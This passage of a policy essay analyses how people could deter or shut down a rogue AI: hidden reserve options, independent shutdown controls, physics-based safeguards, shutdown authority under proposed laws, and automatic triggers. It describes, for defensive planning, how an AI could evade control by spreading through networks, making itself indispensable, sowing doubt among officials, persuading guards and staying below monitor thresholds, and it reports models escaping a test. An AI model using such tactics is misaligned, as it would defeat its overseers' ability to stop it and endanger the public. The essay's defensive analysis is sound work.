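People can also keep some secrets off computers, but only if few people know them. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1 percent chance per year of putting it somewhere an AI could read it. With ten people, the secret has about a 90 percent chance of lasting a year. With 100 people the chance is 37 percent, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. A small team could hide a reserve model in a locked room, but an AI will always be able to learn about a national program to harden the power grid.

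### A secret force can't deter

A capability can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it, but many modern capabilities work only while they are secret. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a machine that will automatically destroy all life on Earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons. The machine deters nobody because the Soviet Union hasn't told anyone about it, although, unlike those modern capabilities, it would have worked just as well if everyone had known.

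For example, the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. American leaders kept this quiet because they feared the Soviets would find countermeasures. A spy ring eventually revealed the ability to the Soviets, who responded, and the United States needed years to recover even part of it.

The same problem arises with an AI because deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of the chance of a successful reply. Suppose the options it knows about have a 30 percent chance of stopping it, and people also have a secret option that would work half the time. The true chance of stopping it is then 65 percent. An AI that would be deterred only by a chance of at least 40 percent would still attack, because it would estimate the chance at 30 percent. People would stop it about two times in three, but they could have prevented the attack by revealing the secret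 option. If the AI could disable that option once it knew about it, however, revealing it would bring the true chance back down to 30 percent.

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, summarized the Pentagon's approach in 2016 as "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." To decide which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal, Green and Long suggest asking whether a capability is unique and how easily the other side could counter it.

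They give two Cold War examples. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American electronic warfare program meant to disrupt Soviet military command. The program would have been hard to replace, and the Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States had strong reasons to hide it. In 1983, however, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The United States had other ways to gather such intelligence, and the Soviet air defense forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

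Green and Long conclude in *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article in *International Security*, that states are more likely to signal a secret capability when they could duplicate it and when the adversary may be unable to respond. They note that most earlier work emphasized how little reason states have to signal such capabilities.

By these criteria, people should advertise hand-operated shutdown controls, because there can be many of them and an AI that knows about them can do little except move elsewhere. People should hide a new method of detecting rogue agents, because it might stop working once an agent had read about it. An AI would probably adapt much faster than the Soviet air defense forces did, so there is more reason to hide anything that a software change could defeat.

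Disclosing a capability may also help outsiders copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk in *Correspondence*, an exchange with Green and Long. It would be an obvious worry with a hunter AI, because a published design could help someone else build a program that breaks into computers and copies itself.

Secrecy also makes an option harder for its owners to use. Few American officials have access to all the relevant secret programs, even in classified war games. One participant described the hidden capabilities in these games as "magic pixie dust", because players had to trust that they existed and would work. Engineers who don't know about a reserve model can't connect it to their equipment or notice that nobody has ordered a part it needs.

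### Announcing a reserve but not describing it

A government could announce that it has a reserve without saying what or where it is. Green and Long expect an adversary to doubt such a claim. A government with no reserve would have just as much reason to announce one, so the announcement alone is weak evidence.

But the AI doesn't have to be convinced. Suppose again that the options it knows about have a 30 percent chance of stopping it, and that the announced reserve, if real, would work 80 percent of the time. If the AI thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the reserve is real, its estimate of the chance of a successful reply becomes

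1 − 0.70 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.44,

which is above the 0.40 threshold. Even an 18 percent chance that the reserve exists would be about enough. The announcement wouldn't deter a very ambitious AI with a threshold of 0.90, because certainty that the reserve existed would raise the estimate only to 0.86.

A government can make its claim to have a capability more believable by showing what the capability does while hiding how it works. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviets learn that the technology was real, but fed them false information about the details. In 1988 the CIA judged that the Soviets had a better idea of what they would face, and it had no evidence that they had built a system to counter stealth aircraft. Much of this account rests on allegations and on the claims of people involved.

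The equivalent for an AI might be a supervised exercise in which independent inspectors watch a team restore a hospital's services from an offline reserve, then publish the result without revealing the location or method. An AI might suspect that the exercise was staged, but the inspectors' report would be stronger evidence than a press release.

According to Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, another benefit of revealing only part of a capability is that rivals may spend resources countering something they don't fully understand. A rogue AI that searched for a hidden reserve would use up time and compute, and might expose itself. But a hint that something is hidden might also lead the AI to attack more widely in the hope of hitting it.

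Outright bluffing about their reserves would also make it harder for people to convince an AI that they will keep their promise to leave it running if it behaves.

### Could anything stay hidden?

Nuclear strategists disagree about whether better sensors and AI analysis will make it impossible to hide a retaliatory force. *The Standstill Conundrum* bases its pessimistic forecast for submarines on quantum sensing, a new and more sensitive kind of measurement. Gottemoeller long doubted that anyone could make the oceans transparent, but began to question that view when quantum sensors seemed close to being ready for use outside the laboratory.

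Pimpale argues that the satellites and missile defenses needed for a disarming strike rely on known technology but are too expensive or too slow to build in the necessary numbers, and that AI could change that by automating much of the design work. Defenders would respond with decoys and tunnels, but Pimpale expects the country with better AI to adapt faster, and estimates that it could be ready to strike two to five years after gaining a sufficient lead.

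Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt this, largely because hiding can be cheap. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and an army can make its missile trucks drive faster. Lalwani added that an attacker can't be certain it has found every weapon unless it is also certain it has seen through every trick.

The defender also has an advantage because the attacker has to find every weapon. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding each of ten hidden weapons, and the searches are independent, it has only a 60 percent chance of finding all ten. For a 99 percent chance of finding them all, it would need a 99.9 percent chance of finding each one. If there are also 90 decoys and the attacker mistakes 5 percent of them for weapons, it will waste part of its attack on four or five decoys.

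Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who proposed digital vermin, argues that AI may make deception more effective than detection. In the 1983 film *WarGames*, a computer simulates a Soviet attack so well that officers believe it. Geist and Blumenthal (*Military Deception*, 2019) think the film was more prescient than the promise that AI would let commanders see everything on the battlefield.

Geist developed the argument in a 2023 book, *Deterrence under Uncertainty*. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the book's central idea as AI acting as a "fog of war machine" that would allow nuclear deterrence to survive. According to a review by Karadeniz (2025), Geist means whole systems of deception that combine techniques such as deepfakes, false signals and tricks that fool radar. More sensors can't fully overcome this deception,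 because analysts still have to decide which data to believe.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two sides. It argues that a strike meant to find and destroy every weapon is unlikely to succeed by itself, since camouflage and decoys are cheap. But it also argues that hiding weapons mostly gains time, which helps only a country that uses the time to develop better protection.

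A human reserve against an AI would be easier to hide than a submarine fleet in some respects. No satellite could detect a disk in a safe or an agreement between two engineers, and the AI could search only with the cameras, phones and records it could reach. It also couldn't easily rehearse its attack. Winter-Levy noted that states can't test malware on a rival's real nuclear command network, because the test might look like the start of a war, so they have to rely on models built from limited knowledge.

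Other differences favor the AI. It might already be working inside the networks it planned to attack, so it would know them far better than a foreign spy. Geist's argument applies to both sides, since the tools that could hide a human reserve could also hide copies of the AI. People might have the advantage in hiding physical things, but the AI would probably be better at producing false data.

People might also not know when their concealment had failed. Winter-Levy distinguished between filling the ocean with sensors, which rivals would notice, and getting better at analyzing data already collected, which they might not. An AI would mostly improve in the second way. It could use old delivery records to locate a reserve without any visible change. Secrecy is therefore useful as extra protection for an option that would still work if the AI found it, but unreliable as the main protection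 for one that wouldn't.

### What independence adds

Suppose people have three options, each with a 20 percent chance of surviving an AI's first strike and stopping it. If the three are independent of each other, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.80³ = 0.488,

or about 49 percent. That is enough to deter an AI whose threshold is 0.40. But if all three depend on the same login system, and they work only when that system survives, the chance is still 20 percent.

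Separating just one of them from the other two would raise the chance to 36 percent. Improving all three from 20 to 30 percent without removing the shared weakness would raise it only to 30 percent.

Most real cases fall between full independence and complete dependence. Suppose there is an even chance that a hidden flaw will disable all three options at once. If each still has a 20 percent chance of working overall, the chance that at least one works is about 39 percent, just below the threshold. Requiring one official to approve all three can cause the same drop. If the official approves four times in five, the 49 percent chance for independent options also falls to 39 percent.

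Deterrence depends on how independent the options look to the AI. An AI that can see the whole network may know about a shared weakness the owners have missed. The owners would count on a 49 percent chance and believe they had deterred the AI, but the AI would see a 20 percent chance and attack.

*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* recommends a related approach for the American nuclear deterrent. The United States would prepare a wide variety of weapons, including some it has developed but chosen not to deploy, so that no single breakthrough could defeat them all. The paper's concern is that AI might find weaknesses in existing weapons faster than anyone could fix them, since even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. The paper acknowledges that this approach could start an arms race. A varied set of shutdown options would be less provocative, because hand-operated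 breakers and printed contact lists don't threaten another country.

Variety becomes less valuable as an AI's ambitions grow. Against an AI with a threshold of 0.90, people would need 11 independent options with a 20 percent chance each, and it's hard to think of 11 that share nothing.

### Defenses based on physics and mathematics

An AI much smarter than its opponents might find weaknesses that none of them had imagined. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater therefore suggest building defenses on limits that no amount of intelligence can change. They look for these in computation, information theory, and the difficulty of moving physical objects. Security engineers would combine these limits into procedures that people could follow, and state exactly what they assume the attacker can do.

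In the paper's example, two people, Alice and Bob, send a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob add protection. They take their secret keys offline, use metal shielding that blocks radio signals, and switch to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally, they use a one-time pad, a list of random digits as long as the message.

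To encrypt a message with a one-time pad, Alice flips each digit of the message where the pad has a 1. If the message is 1011 and the pad is 0110, she sends 1101. Bob has the same pad and flips the same digits back. AIvan sees only 1101, which could have come from any of the 16 possible messages, each with a different pad. Since all the pads are equally likely, AIvan learns only the length of the message, however intelligent it is. Alice and Bob must keep the pad secret, use it only once and exchange it safely beforehand, normally by hand.

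The pad stops AIvan from reading the message but not from blocking or altering it. For an emergency order, proving who sent it may matter more than keeping it secret. If both sides have a random six-digit code on paper and use it only once, even a superintelligent forger would have a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it on a single attempt.

Ordinary encryption gives a weaker guarantee, because it relies on certain calculations taking too long to be useful. *10 quick takes about AGI* argues that the mathematical theory of hard problems does not limit what an AI can do in practice. The theory mainly concerns methods that solve every case of a problem as the cases grow larger, but an attacker may need to solve only one. Geist suggests that finding hidden weapons may be computationally too hard even for very advanced AI. The same objection applies to this suggestion, which Winter-Levy also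 hesitated to accept.

Gruetzemacher builds on Vermeer and Heitzenrater's work and wants to remove any attack that an AI could be sure would succeed. One proposal is to build a hardware check into robots that stops them from working unless they regularly receive a coded authorization from equipment that people control. Like the keep-alive signal for chips, this would be only as safe as the key and the people who protect it.

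Those people are the main weakness. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that an AI can't count on persuading someone, and that each attempt could expose it. They suggest requiring several people to act together. If an AI has a 30 percent chance of persuading each of three guards, and their decisions are independent, it has a 2.7 percent chance of persuading all three. But if the same forged order would convince either all of them or none, the chance is still 30 percent.

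The same rule would be harmful for shutting the AI down. If three people all had to agree to a shutdown, the AI would need to dissuade only one of them, and would have about a 66 percent chance of doing so. It makes more sense to require several people to agree before an AI is restarted or released, but to let any one of them stop it, although this would cause more mistaken shutdowns.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* criticizes the proposal for relying on safeguards that people have already beaten. Stuxnet got into an air-gapped site, and an attacker can get past shielding or encryption by manipulating the people who use them. The article also cites an experiment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, played a confined AI and often talked a human gatekeeper into releasing it. It describes requiring several people to act together as the most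 promising part of the proposal, but expresses doubt that anyone could protect all the world's vulnerable equipment in time, especially if AI improved quickly.

Stuxnet is strong evidence that an air gap can fail in practice. The gap blocks signals only as long as nobody carries anything across it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater expect good defenses to slow an AI down and make it easier to notice, but they don't promise perfect protection. That is a reasonable aim for a few crucial things, such as the codes that confirm a shutdown order and the breakers that carry it out. Defending every power plant, water system and factory this way would take many years, and each would still have employees whom an AI could try to persuade.

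## Who would give the order, and would they give it?

A shutdown control is useless if nobody orders its use. Three independent options with a 20 percent chance each have about a 49 percent chance of stopping an AI between them, but only if somebody gives the order. If the order is only 50 percent likely, the chance falls to

0.50 × 0.488 = 0.244,

or about 24 percent. An AI with a threshold of 40 percent would comply in the first case and attack in the second. To get back above 40 percent with the same equipment, people would have to be at least 82 percent likely to give the order. Better equipment can't fully make up for hesitation either, because with a 50 percent chance of an order, even flawless controls would stop the AI only half the time.

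Slow decisions have a similar effect. Suppose an order is certain to come, but the options lose a tenth of their remaining chance of success every hour because the AI is copying itself to new machines. After about six and a half hours of discussion, the chance is down to 24 percent again. An AI could therefore greatly weaken a second-strike force just by keeping the people in charge unsure of what was happening.

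### Rehearsing the decision

RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise gives some idea of how officials might behave. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 participants each time. They played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the American president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, including everyone in the fourth group, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

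In the first of two turns, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people have died in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, intelligence confirms that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide, started taking over factories, and haven't communicated with anyone.

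The players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to mobilize before China could move against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China over Taiwan while asking for its help with American and Chinese networks, so a wrong guess would have made the right response much harder.

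An AI could exploit this by leaving enough evidence against China to keep the committee arguing, without having to convince anyone that it was innocent.

Players did find some measures that made sense whoever was responsible. They wanted to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolate data centers that might be compromised, and make plans to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Fear of further attacks also made them more willing to take disruptive preventive action, which is some evidence that officials would not freeze.

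All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they had to start from the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also asked for estimates of the social and economic harm their emergency measures would cause.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the AI, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wished that they had a shutdown plan and that both governments had set up a channel to Beijing before the crisis. Two groups also discussed what to tell the public, and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some thought the threat might justify it, while others feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the response.

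The exercise is better evidence about what officials would need to know than about whether they would act. Smith and colleagues report the themes of the discussions but not how many players favored each measure. Each session lasted two hours, and no player faced the real consequences of cutting off a city's water. All the players also learned who was behind the attack after a week of game time. In a real attack, officials might receive several intelligence reports, only one of them naming the AI, and the AI might have written the others.

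### Who can order a shutdown now?

A developer can stop a model on its own machines without asking anyone. The law is much less clear about who can force a company to do it, or who can act when the developer doesn't control the machines.

The US government has already forced one company, Anthropic, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Commerce Department did this on June 12, 2026, using export controls, which restrict what American companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic restored the models on July 1. An executive order that same month had disclaimed any licensing requirement for AI models, but Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

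The episode shows that the US government can get a commercial model withdrawn without a new law. It is weaker evidence that the government could shut down a rogue AI, because Anthropic controlled the models and complied. Export controls give the government leverage over companies that want to stay within the law, but not over a copy of the weights on a stranger's server.

Congress is considering a more direct power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system, after consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. The homeland security secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include an AI interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a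 goal its developer or operator didn't intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in economic damage.

The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and records, and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. Keeping the weights makes an order easier to give, because the company could restart the model after a false alarm.

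Defying an order could lead to a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is about 15 times the daily revenue of a company that earns $500 million a year from its model, but about 15 percent of the daily revenue of one that earns $50 billion.

The bill applies only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only to companies that offer them to others and earned at least $500 million from them the year before. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government might argue that the test ended when the models broke into another company's systems, but the developer could dispute that, and the dispute would take time to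 resolve.

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on July 23. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have since elected to their fourth-ranking post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If it doesn't, the bill's supporters will have to reintroduce it. Feldgoise and colleagues link to two more federal kill-switch proposals, one in the Senate and one from Representative Kean in the House.

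California may act sooner. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules and revived the idea of a kill switch from a bill he had vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). The order didn't itself give anyone the power to shut down a model, but it led to recommendations that the state published on November 18 with the announcement *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The recommendations would require companies to have verified plans for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

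Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) reports that the state would use the kill switch when a company refused to contain a dangerous system. The panel also wants companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The federal bill would allow 15 days, which is a long time when a model's weights can leave a data center in minutes.

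None of the California recommendations is law yet. Legislators can introduce bills starting December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority". Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, might limit what they can do, because it would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as incident reporting. According to Broadband Breakfast, one of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter rules, but hasn't published new bill text.

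### An order still has to reach the switch

Colgan and colleagues think proposals like these focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. They conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its power, neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly and legally.

The criticism is only partly fair to the House bill, which would require companies to maintain the ability to stop a model and would have the government verify that they had used it. But orders under the bill would go to the company responsible for the AI system, and the bill would give no new power over landlords, internet carriers or utilities.

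That gap matters in Brown University's example of a mid-sized firm whose agent runs on leased machines. The developer that licensed the model might be big enough for the bill to cover, but it has no control over the agent. The firm runs the agent, but it probably doesn't earn $500 million from it and may not offer it to anyone else. So even if the secretary of homeland security were convinced of the danger, the bill might not allow an order to anyone who controls the agent.

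People may also not agree quickly enough that the AI is out of control, and Colgan and colleagues expect an AI to encourage the disagreement. A law can reduce this disagreement by naming one person to decide and defining what counts as an incident, but it can't provide evidence that one has occurred. The House bill also requires the secretary to consult two other officials, and an AI might mislead them too.

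### How much harm is a shutdown worth?

An official with clear authority would still have to decide whether the danger justified the harm. Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much disruption they cause.

| Class | Typical measures | Who would probably decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating one system, closing one data center | The developer or the building's operator |
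| 1 | Shutting down cloud regions, cutting parts of the network, disabling robots | National officials, with help from other countries |
| 2 | Widespread shutdown of power and industrial production | The highest political leaders |

Gruetzemacher proposes that officials should be ready to use a class of measures when the harm from the AI is roughly as large as the harm the measures would cause. Closing one data center might be reasonable after a fairly minor incident. Turning off a country's power would make sense only if the alternative was worse, such as people permanently losing control of their future.

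This rule works better if officials count the harm they expect to prevent, and allow for the chance that the warning is false or the shutdown fails. If they counted only the damage already done, an AI that did little visible harm while copying itself around the world would stay below every threshold until it was too late.

Suppose officials are warned that an AI will do 100 units of harm unless it is stopped. A network shutdown has an even chance of stopping it, so if the warning is correct, the shutdown prevents 50 units of harm on average. The shutdown also does 30 units of harm itself, whether or not the warning is correct. Officials should therefore order it only if they are more than 60 percent sure of the warning (30 ÷ 50 = 0.60). Closing one building, if it did 1 unit of harm and had the same chance of success, would be worthwhile if they were more than 2 percent sure.

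This arithmetic goes wrong when the harm is human extinction, because almost any number assigned to it is so large that even a tiny chance seems to justify shutting off the power. Leaders who reasoned this way might cause a catastrophe every time somebody produced an alarming report. Gruetzemacher therefore requires very high confidence for Class 2 measures, but concedes that officials may not be able to get it quickly. They may then have to choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that arrives too late, and no formula seems likely to remove that conflict.

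The urgency of the decision depends on the AI's abilities and on how deeply it is embedded in important systems. Gruetzemacher distinguishes four cases. A weak AI with few connections is a nuisance. A swarm of fairly weak agents spread across many devices is hard to eradicate because of its numbers. A capable AI that is deeply embedded and resists control is the worst case. The fourth case is a capable AI that has just escaped and still depends on computers people can identify. Gruetzemacher calls this brief period the "self-exfiltration window".

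Officials would do best to act during that window, when closing one or two buildings might be enough. Gruetzemacher expects few incidents that require closing just two or three data centers, because an AI that has got beyond one is likely to have spread to many. If a committee spent a day deciding whether to close a building, it might have no moderate option left and have to consider cutting off a country's networks.

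### Would an AI believe the threat?

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would badly hurt the person making it. People want an AI to think they would cut the power if it attacked, but after an attack they might well decide that cutting the power wouldn't make things better. An AI that could predict this would largely ignore the threat.

Nuclear deterrence has the same problem. A shutdown is easier to justify than nuclear retaliation because it might end the attack. But it is also more certain to do harm at home than a missile fired at another country, because the first people to suffer from a power cut would be hospital patients and the voters and relatives of whoever ordered it.

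An AI could make the threat even less believable by making itself useful. If it ran hospital schedules and water treatment in a thousand towns, a shutdown would do more harm, and officials would need to be surer before ordering one. It could also do its damage slowly, so that on any day tolerating it looked better than a blackout.

Preparing society for a shutdown, by contrast, lowers the certainty officials need before giving the order. Suppose that food stocks, backup power and practiced manual procedures reduce the harm from the network shutdown in the example from 30 units to 10. Officials would then need to be only 20 percent sure of the warning. With the same AI and the same switch, officials who were 40 percent sure would give the order in the prepared country but not in the unprepared one.

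An AI can make the same calculation. If it expected to keep officials' confidence at or below 40 percent, it would have little to fear from the unprepared country. This is why Gruetzemacher thinks resilience deters as well as protects. People also don't need to hide this resilience, because they want an AI that reads about a country's food stocks to learn that the country could survive a shutdown.

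Preparing for a blackout is stronger evidence that a government could go through with one than that it would. Governments also store food and fuel for storms and wars, so full warehouses don't prove that a president would order a blackout. It would be more convincing if leaders publicly practiced giving the order, especially if operators then cut power in one region for a few hours.

If people can shut down an AI without much harm to themselves, they may do so on slight suspicion, and an AI that expects this has more reason to attack first. A government that prepares for a shutdown should therefore state what it won't shut down at least as clearly as what it will. The House bill does a little of this by defining covered incidents, but its phrase "a goal that is not a goal intended by the developer or operator" could describe many ordinary software faults.

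### Letting a machine decide

One way to overcome hesitation is to use an automatic trigger, which stops an AI when some measurement crosses a limit. Stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when safety readings leave their normal range, without anyone having to approve it at the time.

An automatic trigger can act in seconds, while a person might hesitate out of concern for their career, or be swayed by an AI's threats, flattery or promise of a cure for cancer. But the trigger can still receive false data, and an AI that knew its threshold could stay just below it. A person might notice that something was wrong even though every reading looked normal.

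Gruetzemacher recommends automatic triggers mainly for accidents, such as many AI agents reacting to each other too fast for people to follow. Breaking the connection usually ends such an accident, and people can then reset the system. Against an AI that is deliberately resisting, Gruetzemacher prefers measures that people authorize step by step and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. More severe measures require approval from more senior people.

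This division makes sense when people can tell an accident from an attack, but they may not be able to at first. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell them apart. It may be safer to base the division on how much harm a mistake would do. Stopping one research job by mistake wastes some computing time, so a company can tolerate several false alarms a day. A trigger that checked a country's networks every hour and gave a false alarm once in 10,000 checks would shut them down by mistake nearly once a year.

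Automatic triggers also miss attacks. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times, the monitors missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight in all ten. Anthropic had designed the attacks for the test, so these figures may not apply to ordinary misbehavior. But a trigger that catches an attack half the time leaves the same 24 percent chance of stopping the AI as an official who gives the order half the time.

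Using both the trigger and an official would help if they failed for different reasons. If the trigger works half the time and an official independently gives the order in half of the remaining cases, one or the other orders the shutdown 75 percent of the time. The overall chance of stopping the AI rises to about 37 percent, still short of 40. If the official relies on the same monitoring as the trigger, using both may hardly help.

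As a compromise, OpenAI told its responders after the Hugging Face breach to pause an AI's activity when the monitoring system raises an alert, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under a rule like this, a responder who can't decide has to stop the AI. An AI trying to keep running would have to convince the responder within half an hour that nothing was wrong.

According to Axios, OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face, so 30 minutes would have been quick enough. Half an hour would be too slow if an AI were already sending out its weights, which might take only minutes. A company could block outgoing traffic automatically as soon as the alarm went off, and give its staff the half hour to decide about everything else. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for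 severe problems. In its September incident, the alert arrived promptly but the automatic shutdown then failed, which is a reason to keep a person watching even if shutdowns become fully automatic.

Automatic triggers are hardest to justify for Class 2 measures, because a false alarm could kill people on a huge scale. Gruetzemacher still allows for one with an extremely high threshold, in case an AI has already made it impossible for people to respond properly. Power and network operators could also have a standing instruction to shut down if they lose contact with the government. An AI couldn't prevent that shutdown by cutting the government's communications. But a severe solar storm might cut them too, and the operators would then turn off any power that still worked. An AI might also cut communications on purpose to trigger the shutdown, if it could survive one better than people could.
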